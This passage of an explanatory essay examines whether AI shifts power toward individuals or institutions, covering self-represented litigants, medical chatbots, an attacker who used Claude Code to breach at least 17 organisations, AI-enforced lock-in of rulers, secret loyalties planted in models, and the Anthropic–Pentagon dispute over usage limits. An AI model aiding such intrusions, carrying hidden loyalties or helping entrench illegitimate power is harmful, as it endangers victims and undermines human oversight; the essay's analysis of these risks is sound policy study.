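It is also unclear how much of the increase in cases AI caused. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that household debt was growing. In 2025, federal agencies also cut back their work for consumers and victims of discrimination. Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. But Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about three points a year afterwards. Given that timing, AI probably played some part.

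AI may help most in disputes too small to justify a lawyer. SlashGear's *Free Legal Advice From ChatGPT Actually Helped A Man* describes Rafal Goral, a refinery worker in Essex who refused to pay a £100 parking charge. ChatGPT drafted his letters and his defence. The demand grew to about £300, and the parking company dropped it in September 2026, weeks before the hearing. The company gave no reason and disputes Goral's account, so ChatGPT's help may not have been decisive. But if answering a competent defence costs £500, the company loses money on a £300 claim even if it wins. Someone in Goral's position can therefore benefit from AI no better than the company's, because he only has to make the dispute expensive. That advantage would shrink if the company automated its legal work too.

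Institutions can also limit what people gain from cheap legal work. Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* reports that a Minnesota man whose handwritten complaint had failed returned with a typed one and 50 further documents, all produced with help from chatbots. The judge dismissed the case and ordered any further filings shredded. Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* reports that an insurer facing dozens of filings from a woman without a lawyer sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT practised law without a licence. If such lawsuits succeed, people without lawyers could lose legal help from chatbots, while insurers would still have their lawyers.

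Self-represented people also lack the commercial databases that lawyers use to check whether a case exists. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) warns that if courts punish false citations without helping people check them, hiring a lawyer may end up cheaper and safer than using AI.

### What about medicine, small firms and investigations?

Medical advice from AI seems to help more when a trained person uses it. In a 2025 study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI helped run the study.

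Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested whether ordinary people could get similar help at home. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources. Many left out details the chatbot needed, or overlooked the right answer among its suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions, but the result shows that free access to expert knowledge doesn't guarantee that people can use it.

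Small firms provide a clearer example of AI strengthening individuals. Maor Shlomo, an Israeli programmer, built Base44, a service that lets people create software by describing what they want. It attracted about 250,000 users within six months with only eight employees. Wix, a much larger company, bought it for $80 million in June 2025. Shlomo became rich, and his customers could make software without hiring a programmer. But the sale also gave a large firm control of a promising competitor, and Base44 depended on AI models that other companies owned.

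Experimental evidence supports the idea that one person with AI can do the work of several. In a study of 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, people working alone with AI produced product-development ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 2025). This weakens one advantage of large firms, their ability to assemble many specialists. They keep other advantages, such as money, established customers and the ability to survive a bad year.

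AI can also help a small newsroom investigate a large institution. For *Missing in Chicago* (2023), the non-profits Invisible Institute and City Bureau used machine learning to search thousands of police misconduct files, which had been released because of earlier litigation. They found 54 allegations relating to missing people, and their series won a Pulitzer Prize. AI can make a police force easier to investigate only if people can get its records, and someone with authority still has to act on what they find.

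### Can one person now attack a large organisation?

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its Claude Code tool to break into at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The AI helped with work that used to take a team, such as finding weak points, stealing passwords and deciding which files to take. It also examined the victims' finances to work out how much ransom to demand, which was sometimes more than $500,000.

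Attacking an institution is easier than running one because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect everything. But easy attacks don't reliably move power from institutions to the public. In one case, the stolen files included medical records, so the victims were individuals as well as organisations. States can also use the same methods. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations.

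Responses to attacks can also reduce everyone's freedom. Anthropic banned the criminal's accounts and improved its detection of similar use, which means watching customers more closely. This monitoring and the limits on who may use the strongest security tools are reasonable precautions, but they give AI companies more control over what individuals may do.

### Would cheap mass destruction require universal surveillance?

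The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning much further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. Deterring other governments would not have prevented every attack, because some individuals would not have cared what happened to them. Bostrom argued that someone may yet discover a technology with similar effects, and that civilisation might survive such a discovery only if states could police everyone's behaviour in advance.

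Partial surveillance would not be enough to stop everyone who wanted to destroy a city. If one person in a million wanted to do it and could, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. If surveillance had a 99.9% chance of stopping each of them, independently of the others, the chance of stopping them all would be 0.999^8,000, or about 0.03%. Even at 99.99%, it would be only 45%. The police would also have to watch all eight billion people, since nobody would know in advance which of them were dangerous.

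Bostrom described how this might work. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and AI would alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He warned that such a system could itself support tyranny, and he did not say that a technology this dangerous must exist. If one does, his argument makes an enormous gain for individuals a reason to give the state nearly unlimited power. Many citizens might support giving it that power if they had already seen a city destroyed.

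The result depends heavily on how many people are willing and able to attack. If there were eight instead of 8,000, a system with a 99.9% chance of stopping each one would have a 99% chance of stopping them all, and police could look for people buying rare materials instead of watching everyone. Bostrom's conclusion is therefore strongest for weapons that need only information and common supplies, and much weaker for those that require a specialised laboratory.

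In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up work on technologies that make defence easier than attack, especially those that don't require trust in a central authority. Better air filters and ultraviolet lamps, for example, could slow the spread of an engineered virus without anyone having to watch the people who might release it. In computing, he favours tools such as encryption and software that is harder to break into.

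AI can help with this kind of defence. In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan described using OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. One person's discovery can protect everyone who installs the fix. But attackers can also study the fix, as Epoch AI's test with Firefox showed.

Bullock and colleagues give Community Notes, on the social network X, as an example of defence against false information. It adds a correction to a post when people with different political views rate the correction as helpful. The method is public, so users can check how it works.

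Defence may not keep up in every field. Filters take years to install, while a virus can spread in weeks, and somebody has to pay to put them in schools and buses. Buterin himself suggested in a 2025 essay that the world might need a way to cut its AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Several international bodies would have to approve the chips' continued operation each week, so no government could use this mechanism alone. Better defence would reduce the need for central control but might not remove it.

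### Could everyone have an AI representative?

Another proposal is to give each person an AI that acts only for them. It could read contracts, negotiate prices, reply to officials and tell representatives what the person thinks about a new law. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins" that might vote on someone's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates as one response to gradual disempowerment.

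*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a post by one of the people behind that recommendation, explains that it may not be enough, because states and companies would have representatives too and could give them more computation. In the post's opening example, people have 60% of the ability to influence events, and companies and states have 20% each. If AI made people three times as effective and companies and states ten times as effective, people's share would fall to 31%, even though each person could do more than before.

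At present, a company relies on human thinking, just as its customers do, so a clever customer sometimes outwits it. Its knowledge is spread across many employees, who misunderstand one another and leave. The post suggests that AI could remove these weaknesses, because a company's agents could share information and pursue the same goal, while individuals' agents would pursue many different goals.

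A small experiment supports the concern about unequal representatives. In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade belongings for 69 of its employees. *Project Deal* reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a parallel test, some people were represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, and others by the much smaller Haiku 4.5. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more per item and saved buyers $2.45. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average deal in the main trial, which was about $22.

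The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with weaker agents did not notice they were losing out. Someone who doesn't notice has no reason to look for a better agent. However, the participants were colleagues trading inexpensive things, and a company with a legal department might exploit an advantage more ruthlessly.

Representatives could still help people join forces. Suppose a landlord unlawfully keeps £200 from each of 5,000 tenants. No tenant would spend more than £200 to recover the money, while the landlord might spend hundreds of thousands to keep the full £1 million. The tenants' representatives could find one another, agree to share the costs and make the agreement binding only if enough people joined. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to make this kind of bargaining much cheaper, and a reply to the post makes a similar point about agents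 with shared values.

But a lease might forbid joint claims, and the tenants would then need a court or parliament to overrule it. For similar reasons, the post concludes that people need both personal AI and something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. Another reply proposes giving every citizen an equally powerful AI within a government-run system. This would reduce inequality between citizens, but they would have to trust the government not to change the AIs meant to defend them against it.

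### Is central control a choice?

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that the technology doesn't determine who controls it. In the 1960s, computers were huge and expensive, and many people associated them with the military. A group of Californian enthusiasts wanted small, cheap ones, and their work led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak accepts that AI is currently moving in the opposite direction, since more computing power makes models more intelligent. He worries that concentrated power may be the default outcome, but he thinks people, institutions and legislators can decide how much efficiency or safety to give up in return for autonomy.

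Barak is also suspicious of the claim that safety requires a single government, company or AI to be in charge. He thinks neither McCarthyism nor the National Security Agency surveillance exposed by Edward Snowden was worth the loss of liberty, even though there were Soviet spies in the United States and the agency was pursuing real terrorists. He wants safeguards, but asks people to test how serious the risks are and how well the safeguards work.

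This is good advice when people can learn from a mistake. It is harder to apply to Bostrom's concern, a weapon that could kill millions the first time someone uses it. Barak's historical examples show that governments may exaggerate what they need to do about a real threat, but the examples don't show that every threat is small enough to tolerate.

Barak's argument also leaves open who would make the choice. A company that keeps humans in charge may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that limits its army's use of AI may fear one that doesn't. Each might prefer a world with more autonomy but be unwilling to act first. Barak is right that laws can change these incentives, but somebody has to pass and enforce them while that is still possible.

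### When does each prediction hold?

AI is likely to strengthen an individual against an institution when her task needs only a modest amount of competent work and she can act on the result without the institution's permission. She also needs a tool that the institution can't take away, and either an alternative to the institution or a court that will hear her case. Institutions are more likely to gain when extra computation keeps improving their results, or when they can change the rules in response to her use of AI.

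Small groups gain more from AI when they can combine. Agents that help 5,000 tenants bring one joint claim could do more for them than agents that help each tenant write a better letter. Much of this advantage disappears if the law lets companies forbid joint claims, or if those companies provide the tenants' agents.

For dangerous technologies, the outcome depends on how much harm one person can do before others can stop it. Decentralised AI is easier to defend politically if software flaws are fixed before attackers can use them and buildings can filter a new virus out of the air. If one person can destroy a city and no defence exists, voters may give the state powers that it could not have taken by force.

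## Could concentrated power become permanent, and how likely is that?

Some writers think AI could lead to lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse for a very long time. Rulers dying, quarrelling, losing wars or running out of money have all helped to end dictatorships, and these writers think AI could stop such events from doing so. A state could then keep emergency powers that voters gave it after a disaster and expected it to give back.

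### When does concentration become extreme?

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) proposes a three-part threshold. AI must help one actor or a small group gain power, they must use that power to severely disempower most people, and their position must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

An ordinary monopoly does not meet this threshold. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips in early 2026, but governments can regulate Nvidia and rivals can try to replace it. Ordinary authoritarian rule doesn't meet it either. North Korea's government severely disempowers about 26 million people, but most of humanity lives elsewhere. Even a permanent dictatorship in China, which has about a sixth of the world's people, would fall short unless it also controlled people abroad. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*,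 a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, does count the permanent loss of one large country to totalitarianism.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, writes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. Most people may already have little say over their own government, but no small group controls all those governments.

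The third part of the threshold is the hardest to apply, because it is difficult to tell whether a regime can't be removed or just hasn't been removed yet. The Soviet Union seemed secure to many observers in 1985, but it dissolved six years later.

### How have autocracies ended?

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet state lasted 74 years and collapsed after its leader tried to reform it. The economist Bryan Caplan asked in an extract on Econlib (2005) whether totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of people's lives, had been short-lived by nature or by accident.

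Caplan gives his full answer in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He thought the main weakness of totalitarian states was succession. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain the system, partly because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off from those countries, but it would then fall behind, and eventually they might be able to remove it at little risk to themselves.

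This account fits the Soviet Union better than it fits autocracies in general. An autocrat who loses power may be replaced by elected leaders, by someone from his own group, or by a rival group that sets up a new autocracy (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, 2014). About half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten. Without help from AI, North Korea's regime has come through two successions since 1948 and has already lasted longer than the Soviet Union did.

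As the figures on coups showed, splits in the elite threaten autocrats more often than peaceful protest does. It is less clear whether someone who seized power is easier to remove than someone who inherited it. *Replication data for the rise predicts the fall* describes a study of non-democracies in which leaders who won power through rebellions, uprisings or major coups were less likely to be ousted than those who took over by normal succession. The researchers' explanation is that a show of strength deters challengers, and using AI to overthrow a powerful government would be a very convincing show of strength. In Archigos, a dataset of the world's leaders, those who took power irregularly between 1945 and 2015 were more likely to lose it irregularly (158 of 308) than those who took office by regular means (213 of 1,472), but the second group includes elected leaders in stable democracies,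 whom hardly anyone tries to overthrow.

Rulers can survive economic failure. Robert Mugabe survived hyperinflation in Zimbabwe in 2008, then lost power in 2017 when the army turned against him. A bad economy is most dangerous to a ruler when it gives soldiers, officials or foreign rivals a reason and an opportunity to act.

### What could AI do about each of these?

Most of the ways AI might protect a ruler depend on technology that does not exist.

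| How rule has ended | What AI might change | What this would need | Does it exist in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies and a successor changes course | AI keeps enforcing the dead ruler's wishes | AI that can run a state and keep the same goals for generations | No |
| Generals or ministers turn on the ruler | AI replaces them or exposes the disloyal ones | AI and robots that can do their jobs; reliable lie detection | No |
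| People revolt | Surveillance stops them organising, and robots replace troops | Cheap monitoring of text and faces; a robot army | The monitoring does, the army does not |
| Another state defeats the regime | A lead in AI brings military supremacy | A way to overcome nuclear deterrence | Not publicly known |
| The economy fails | Machines replace workers and managers | Robots that can build, supply and repair one another | No |

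Governments can already buy surveillance, but Caplan doubted that it would make totalitarian rule last longer, because such regimes were already very stable while their leaders remained committed, and jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep a nation afraid. He thought the real threat to these regimes came from secret sceptics inside the party. AI could search officials' messages for signs of doubt, but a careful official can keep his doubts to himself until he is in charge. Caplan therefore worried more about brain scans, drugs that make people docile, genetic screening and longer lives for dictators, though none of these can yet do what his argument requires.

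If one government ruled the world, it would face no competition from other countries. Its officials would have no freer society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thought a world divided among a few totalitarian states would also be more stable than the twentieth century. He feared that people might accept a world government to protect themselves from some other catastrophe, then find that it had become the greater threat.

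In an interview recorded with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar suggested that concentrated power might also become permanent without a single world ruler. Several states could agree to divide the world's resources and have AI enforce the deal for ever. She said it was not clear that this would be technically possible.

### How could a ruler's wishes outlive him by centuries?

If a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year, it has about an even chance of lasting 34 years and almost no chance of lasting 1,000. It would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07%, roughly a thirtieth of the original, to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. AI would therefore have to protect the regime against nearly every kind of threat.

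*AGI and Lock-in*, first published by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in 2022, explains how concentrated power might become permanent. An institution's founders would record their values in great detail and store many copies. Computers can preserve data almost perfectly by comparing copies and correcting any that differ. For example, if each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of corruption in a year, the chance that two or more are corrupted is only about 0.03%. More copies would reduce that chance further.

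People can preserve a text and still disagree about what it means, as they do with the US Constitution. An institution's founders would therefore also need AGI systems that understood their intentions and could apply them to new cases. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle what the Constitution means. The systems would not age, and they could be moved to new hardware when the old hardware wore out.

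Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution set up using AGI could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. But they assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up and allowed it to defend itself. Their claim is about what AGI would make feasible, not how likely anyone is to do it.

There are also reasons to doubt that it would work as planned. Comparing copies corrects random errors but not a mistake that every copy shares. If the founder never imagined some situation, all the systems might agree on a response he would have hated. Nobody has observed an AI system governing anything for even ten years, so its reliability over a thousand years is untested.

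The founder would also have to decide whether to keep the power to change the system's goals. If he keeps it, someone who captures or deceives him may be able to change them too, but giving it up means living under a government that will no longer take his orders. Many dictators might prefer to keep control during their lifetimes, which would give their rivals a chance to intervene.

### How might a few people gain that much power?

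Hadshar's profile describes three routes, and she worries most about them in combination. The first is a deliberate power grab, such as an AI-enabled coup. The second is that a few people could become rich enough to influence or bypass existing institutions, while governments that get their revenue from AI companies would have less reason to serve the public. The third, which she calls epistemic interference, is that most people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and act together against it.

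She told Qureshi how this might look in the United States. Elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates using AI from big technology companies, and the AI favours people who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best handouts, and they are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and influence what people believe, and many voters might not notice that elections had stopped mattering.

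Hadshar acknowledges that public understanding is the least-studied part of this account. People might distrust AI that praised its makers. She replies that events may move so fast that journalists and judges have to rely on AI to keep up. But the effects in the persuasion experiments faded, which gives little support to the idea that a company could mislead a whole country for years.

The economic route could also lead one country to outgrow the rest of the world. If a country with half the world's output grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would have 99% after about 20 years. But no country has half the world's output today, and a country growing this fast would have to keep its technology from spreading for two decades, while open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones by months.

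A much larger lead might appear if AI took over AI research. MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates that AI's total capacity for cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Once the two are similar, he expects research to speed up enough to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival when AI makes its research ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made 30 months' worth of ordinary progress. The rival then speeds up too, but it is still three months behind, so the gap remains 30 months' worth of ordinary progress.

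Courts and elections would not speed up to match faster technological change. MacAskill notes that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the historical pace. At that rate, a president's four-year term would contain 40 years of technological change.

This argument is weaker where progress depends on physical work. MacAskill himself expects slower gains in fields that need expensive or lengthy experiments, and a company that designs a new weapon still has to build it. Caplan also thought it highly implausible that the first country to make a breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to "realign world politics". The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. But it had few bombs and a war-weary public, and a company with millions of AI workers might not face either limit.

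### What probabilities have people given?

The published estimates concern different events over different periods.

| Who | Event | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A world totalitarian government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 more | 5% | Personal judgement |
| Caplan | The same, if the number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% | Personal judgement |
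| Caplan | The same, if the number of countries falls to one | 25% | Personal judgement |
| 80,000 Hours | Someone entrenches totalitarian rule within roughly a century | About 0.3% | Three guesses multiplied together |

Caplan admits that his 5% estimate involves "complexity and guesswork" (quoted in Econlib, 2008). He put the risk at 25% if the world became a single state, so for the total to be 5%, he must have thought there was roughly a one in five chance of that happening within 1,000 years. His estimate is therefore mainly a forecast about whether countries will merge, and he made it long before modern AI.

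80,000 Hours puts the chance that technology will make entrenchment possible at 25%, the chance that someone will then try it at 25%, and the chance that they will succeed at 5%. Multiplying these gives about a 0.3% chance of entrenchment. 80,000 Hours calls its numbers very uncertain and invites readers to try others. Guesses of 50%, 50% and 20% would give 5%, while 10%, 10% and 1% would give 0.01%. Someone could defend either set, although the first result is 500 times the second.

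80,000 Hours' estimate of 0.3% per century, which adds up to about 3% over ten centuries, is close to Caplan's 5%, but the two cover different outcomes. Caplan estimated the chance of a world government, while 80,000 Hours also counted permanent rule over one large country.

Hadshar's profile gives no probability for extreme concentration of power, but says the chance is high enough to be very concerning. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* says it is fairly likely that people alive today will see events with extremely lasting effects, such as the creation of AGI-enforced institutions. That prediction covers much more than concentrated power, since such institutions could also protect democracy.

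Even the forecasts behind these estimates are unstable. Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A similar question in the same survey, about when machines could fully automate every occupation, produced an answer of 2116, almost 70 years later. No one has seen a permanent government or an AGI, so we have no past cases to show whether 0.3% or 5% is nearer the truth.

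### Why might it not happen?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform society, even if its abilities improve quickly. Organisations have to redesign their work around a new technology, and they adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to change how their buildings were laid out and how people worked. If AI spreads at a similar pace, courts, unions and voters would have time to respond, and rivals would have time to catch up.

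The survey in which only 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on profits fits this view. But some institutions may adopt AI faster than hospitals and banks. A security service may face no regulator, and a dictator can order his ministries to use AI before it is reliable. Slow change could also be permanent. Gradual disempowerment could take decades, and people may find it harder to resist a loss that never becomes a crisis.

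*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a different objection, that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not support the whole path. People who hand decisions to AI may keep the right to overrule or replace it. To show that their loss of power would be permanent, an argument has to explain why every realistic way of regaining it would fail. Much writing on concentrated power explains how a group might get ahead in more detail than why nobody could ever catch up.

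Concentrated power might be less cruel than people fear. Hadshar points out that dictators repress people partly to stay in power, so one who felt completely secure would have less reason to. AI might also make everyone rich. She does not find this very reassuring, because a secure ruler would have no reason to keep helping people once it became inconvenient. He could still be cruel out of spite or fanaticism.

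Past predictions of lasting tyranny have a poor record. In 1941 the political theorist James Burnham expected Germany to win the war and three super-states to divide the world. Orwell later criticised him for assuming that whatever was happening would continue, but Orwell's own forecast of super-states was also wrong. In 1979 the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick wrote that the century gave no grounds for expecting radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves. Ten years later, communist governments across Eastern Europe were giving up power, most with little violence.

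These forecasters mistook a regime's present strength for permanence, and people writing about AI could make the same mistake. But their failed forecasts are weak evidence about a government that no longer needs soldiers or successors, because no such government has existed. Confident predictions of collapse have failed too, such as those many experts have made about North Korea's government since the 1990s.

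### What would change each side's mind?

Lock-in would seem less likely if AI did most AI research and the leading companies were still only months apart, since that would suggest that faster research does not produce a decisive lead. It would also seem less likely if autocrats who automated their governments still lost power to their own generals and ministers as often as before.

Caplan's estimate of the risk also depends on whether countries merge. He thought Europe might become as unified as the United States within a century and that other regions might copy it. Since 2008, Britain has left the European Union and South Sudan has become independent. If countries continue to separate at least as often as they merge, the risk by his estimates is much closer to 0.1% than to 5%.

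Sceptics should become more worried if one company's lead grows from months to years, if large organisations start to replace most of their staff within a few years of getting capable AI, or if machines let a government keep running through a mass refusal by its officials. If experiments showed that AI systems kept the same goals through years of varied work and repeated attempts to change them, one of the main technical doubts about lock-in would be weaker.

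The death of an autocrat whose ministries and security forces already depended on AI would be especially informative about whether concentrated power can become permanent. If his successor could change course as freely as Khrushchev did after Stalin, or Deng Xiaoping after Mao, succession would still give such regimes a chance to change. If the AI systems kept enforcing the dead autocrat's orders against his successor's wishes, the fall of past dictatorships would give little reason to expect AI-dependent ones to fall too.

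## What would keep power divided and open to challenge?

Safeguards have to be in place before a ruler commands an automated army, because he can then ignore any rule he dislikes. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of them on his way to power. But removing a well-known safeguard takes time and attracts attention, and some leaders might never try to seize power if they saw no easy opportunity.

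### Should AI refuse orders from the people who run it?

A developer can train a model to refuse to help anyone seize power. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation past rulers needed. It instructs Claude never to help anyone take extreme and illegitimate control of society, even if Anthropic asks. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that the company itself would avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but it did not specify who would decide that power had become too concentrated.

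A ban on helping with coups would affect few customers, but stricter rules get in the way of ordinary work. For example, Forethought wants AI that does AI research to refuse to plant secret loyalties in models, but researchers learning to detect such loyalties have to plant them in test models. Forethought suggests logging this work for later review or requiring several people to approve it.

Somebody also has to settle unclear cases. If the model follows what the people who wrote its rules intended, they may have had intentions nobody else knew about. If it defers to a committee, the committee could use that authority to take power. If it relies on its own reading, someone may find a loophole it accepts. Forethought's main advice is to test the rules and the models on a vast number of strange cases beforehand.

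Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models, but that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Armies have the most reason to ask for such exceptions. Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any revolt. No government appears to have adopted this rule.

### Who should have to approve a grave order?

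Forethought also proposes requiring several people to approve orders to any large group of autonomous weapons, and possibly letting a court veto unlawful orders. Suppose each official has an independent 10% chance of approving an illegal order, and a 10% chance of being out of reach in an emergency. If one official decides alone, an illegal order has a 10% chance of going through. If five officials must all agree, the chance falls to 0.001%, but all five are available only 59% of the time. If any three of the five are enough, an illegal order has about a 0.9% chance of going through, and at least three officials are available 99% of the time.

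These figures don't apply if a president can appoint and dismiss all five officials, so the officials need to answer to different bodies. The rule would be too slow for shooting down a missile, but it suits larger decisions, such as sending robots into the capital.

Existing rules mostly apply below the top of the chain of command. American missile crews need two people to launch a nuclear weapon, but the president alone can give the order. A Pentagon directive from 2023 required several senior officials to approve many new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use in the field. The directive limits which weapons the army has, but not who may command them.

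### Does it help to buy AI from several suppliers?

If one company supplies all of an army's AI, a secret loyalty in its models could spread through the whole army. Forethought therefore recommends using several suppliers with AI from different developers, because three robot makers using the same model would share its faults. The army would have to pay to test several systems and make them work together.

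In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Having several suppliers gives it some protection against a disloyal one, but doesn't protect the public against the Pentagon, which can replace any supplier that objects to what it wants to do.

### What happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon?

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance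 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI is too unreliable and proper oversight does not exist, but he thought they might one day prove critical to national defence.

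On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label the company a danger while also treating its product as essential.

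Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter that followed was narrower, and Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it affected only customers who used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

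The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes her finding that the risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could have corrected if asked. She also noted that the official who wrote the case for the designation emailed Amodei two days later to say they were "very close" to a deal. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked.

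In Washington, an appeals court upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but held that this law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company could be a risk even with good intentions. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic replied that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor.

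In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon was already about to finish moving its classified work to other companies' models in September, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

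### Should a private company set such limits?

AFPI, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as they can a president. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to phone the company in real time to request an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its two restrictions. If the official's account is right, though, the arrangement would have been a bad one, because an army under attack can't wait for its supplier to approve an exception.

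On the other side, a seller is normally free to refuse work it thinks is wrong. Requiring only that the buyer's use be lawful can be a weak limit, because the executive usually decides first what the law allows, and courts may take years to correct its mistakes. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

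A company's refusal to allow a use of its AI has less effect when the government has other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. If five companies each had an independent 70% chance of refusing a use, the chance that all five refused would be only 17%. A single supplier's refusal would be much more effective, but then one unelected executive would be deciding for the whole country. Company limits are therefore easiest to justify when there are many suppliers, which is also when they have the least effect.

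Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon's terms public, so legislators and courts could examine them. But a legislature is better placed than a company to set lasting limits on how a government watches its own citizens, because it can bind every agency and supplier at once.

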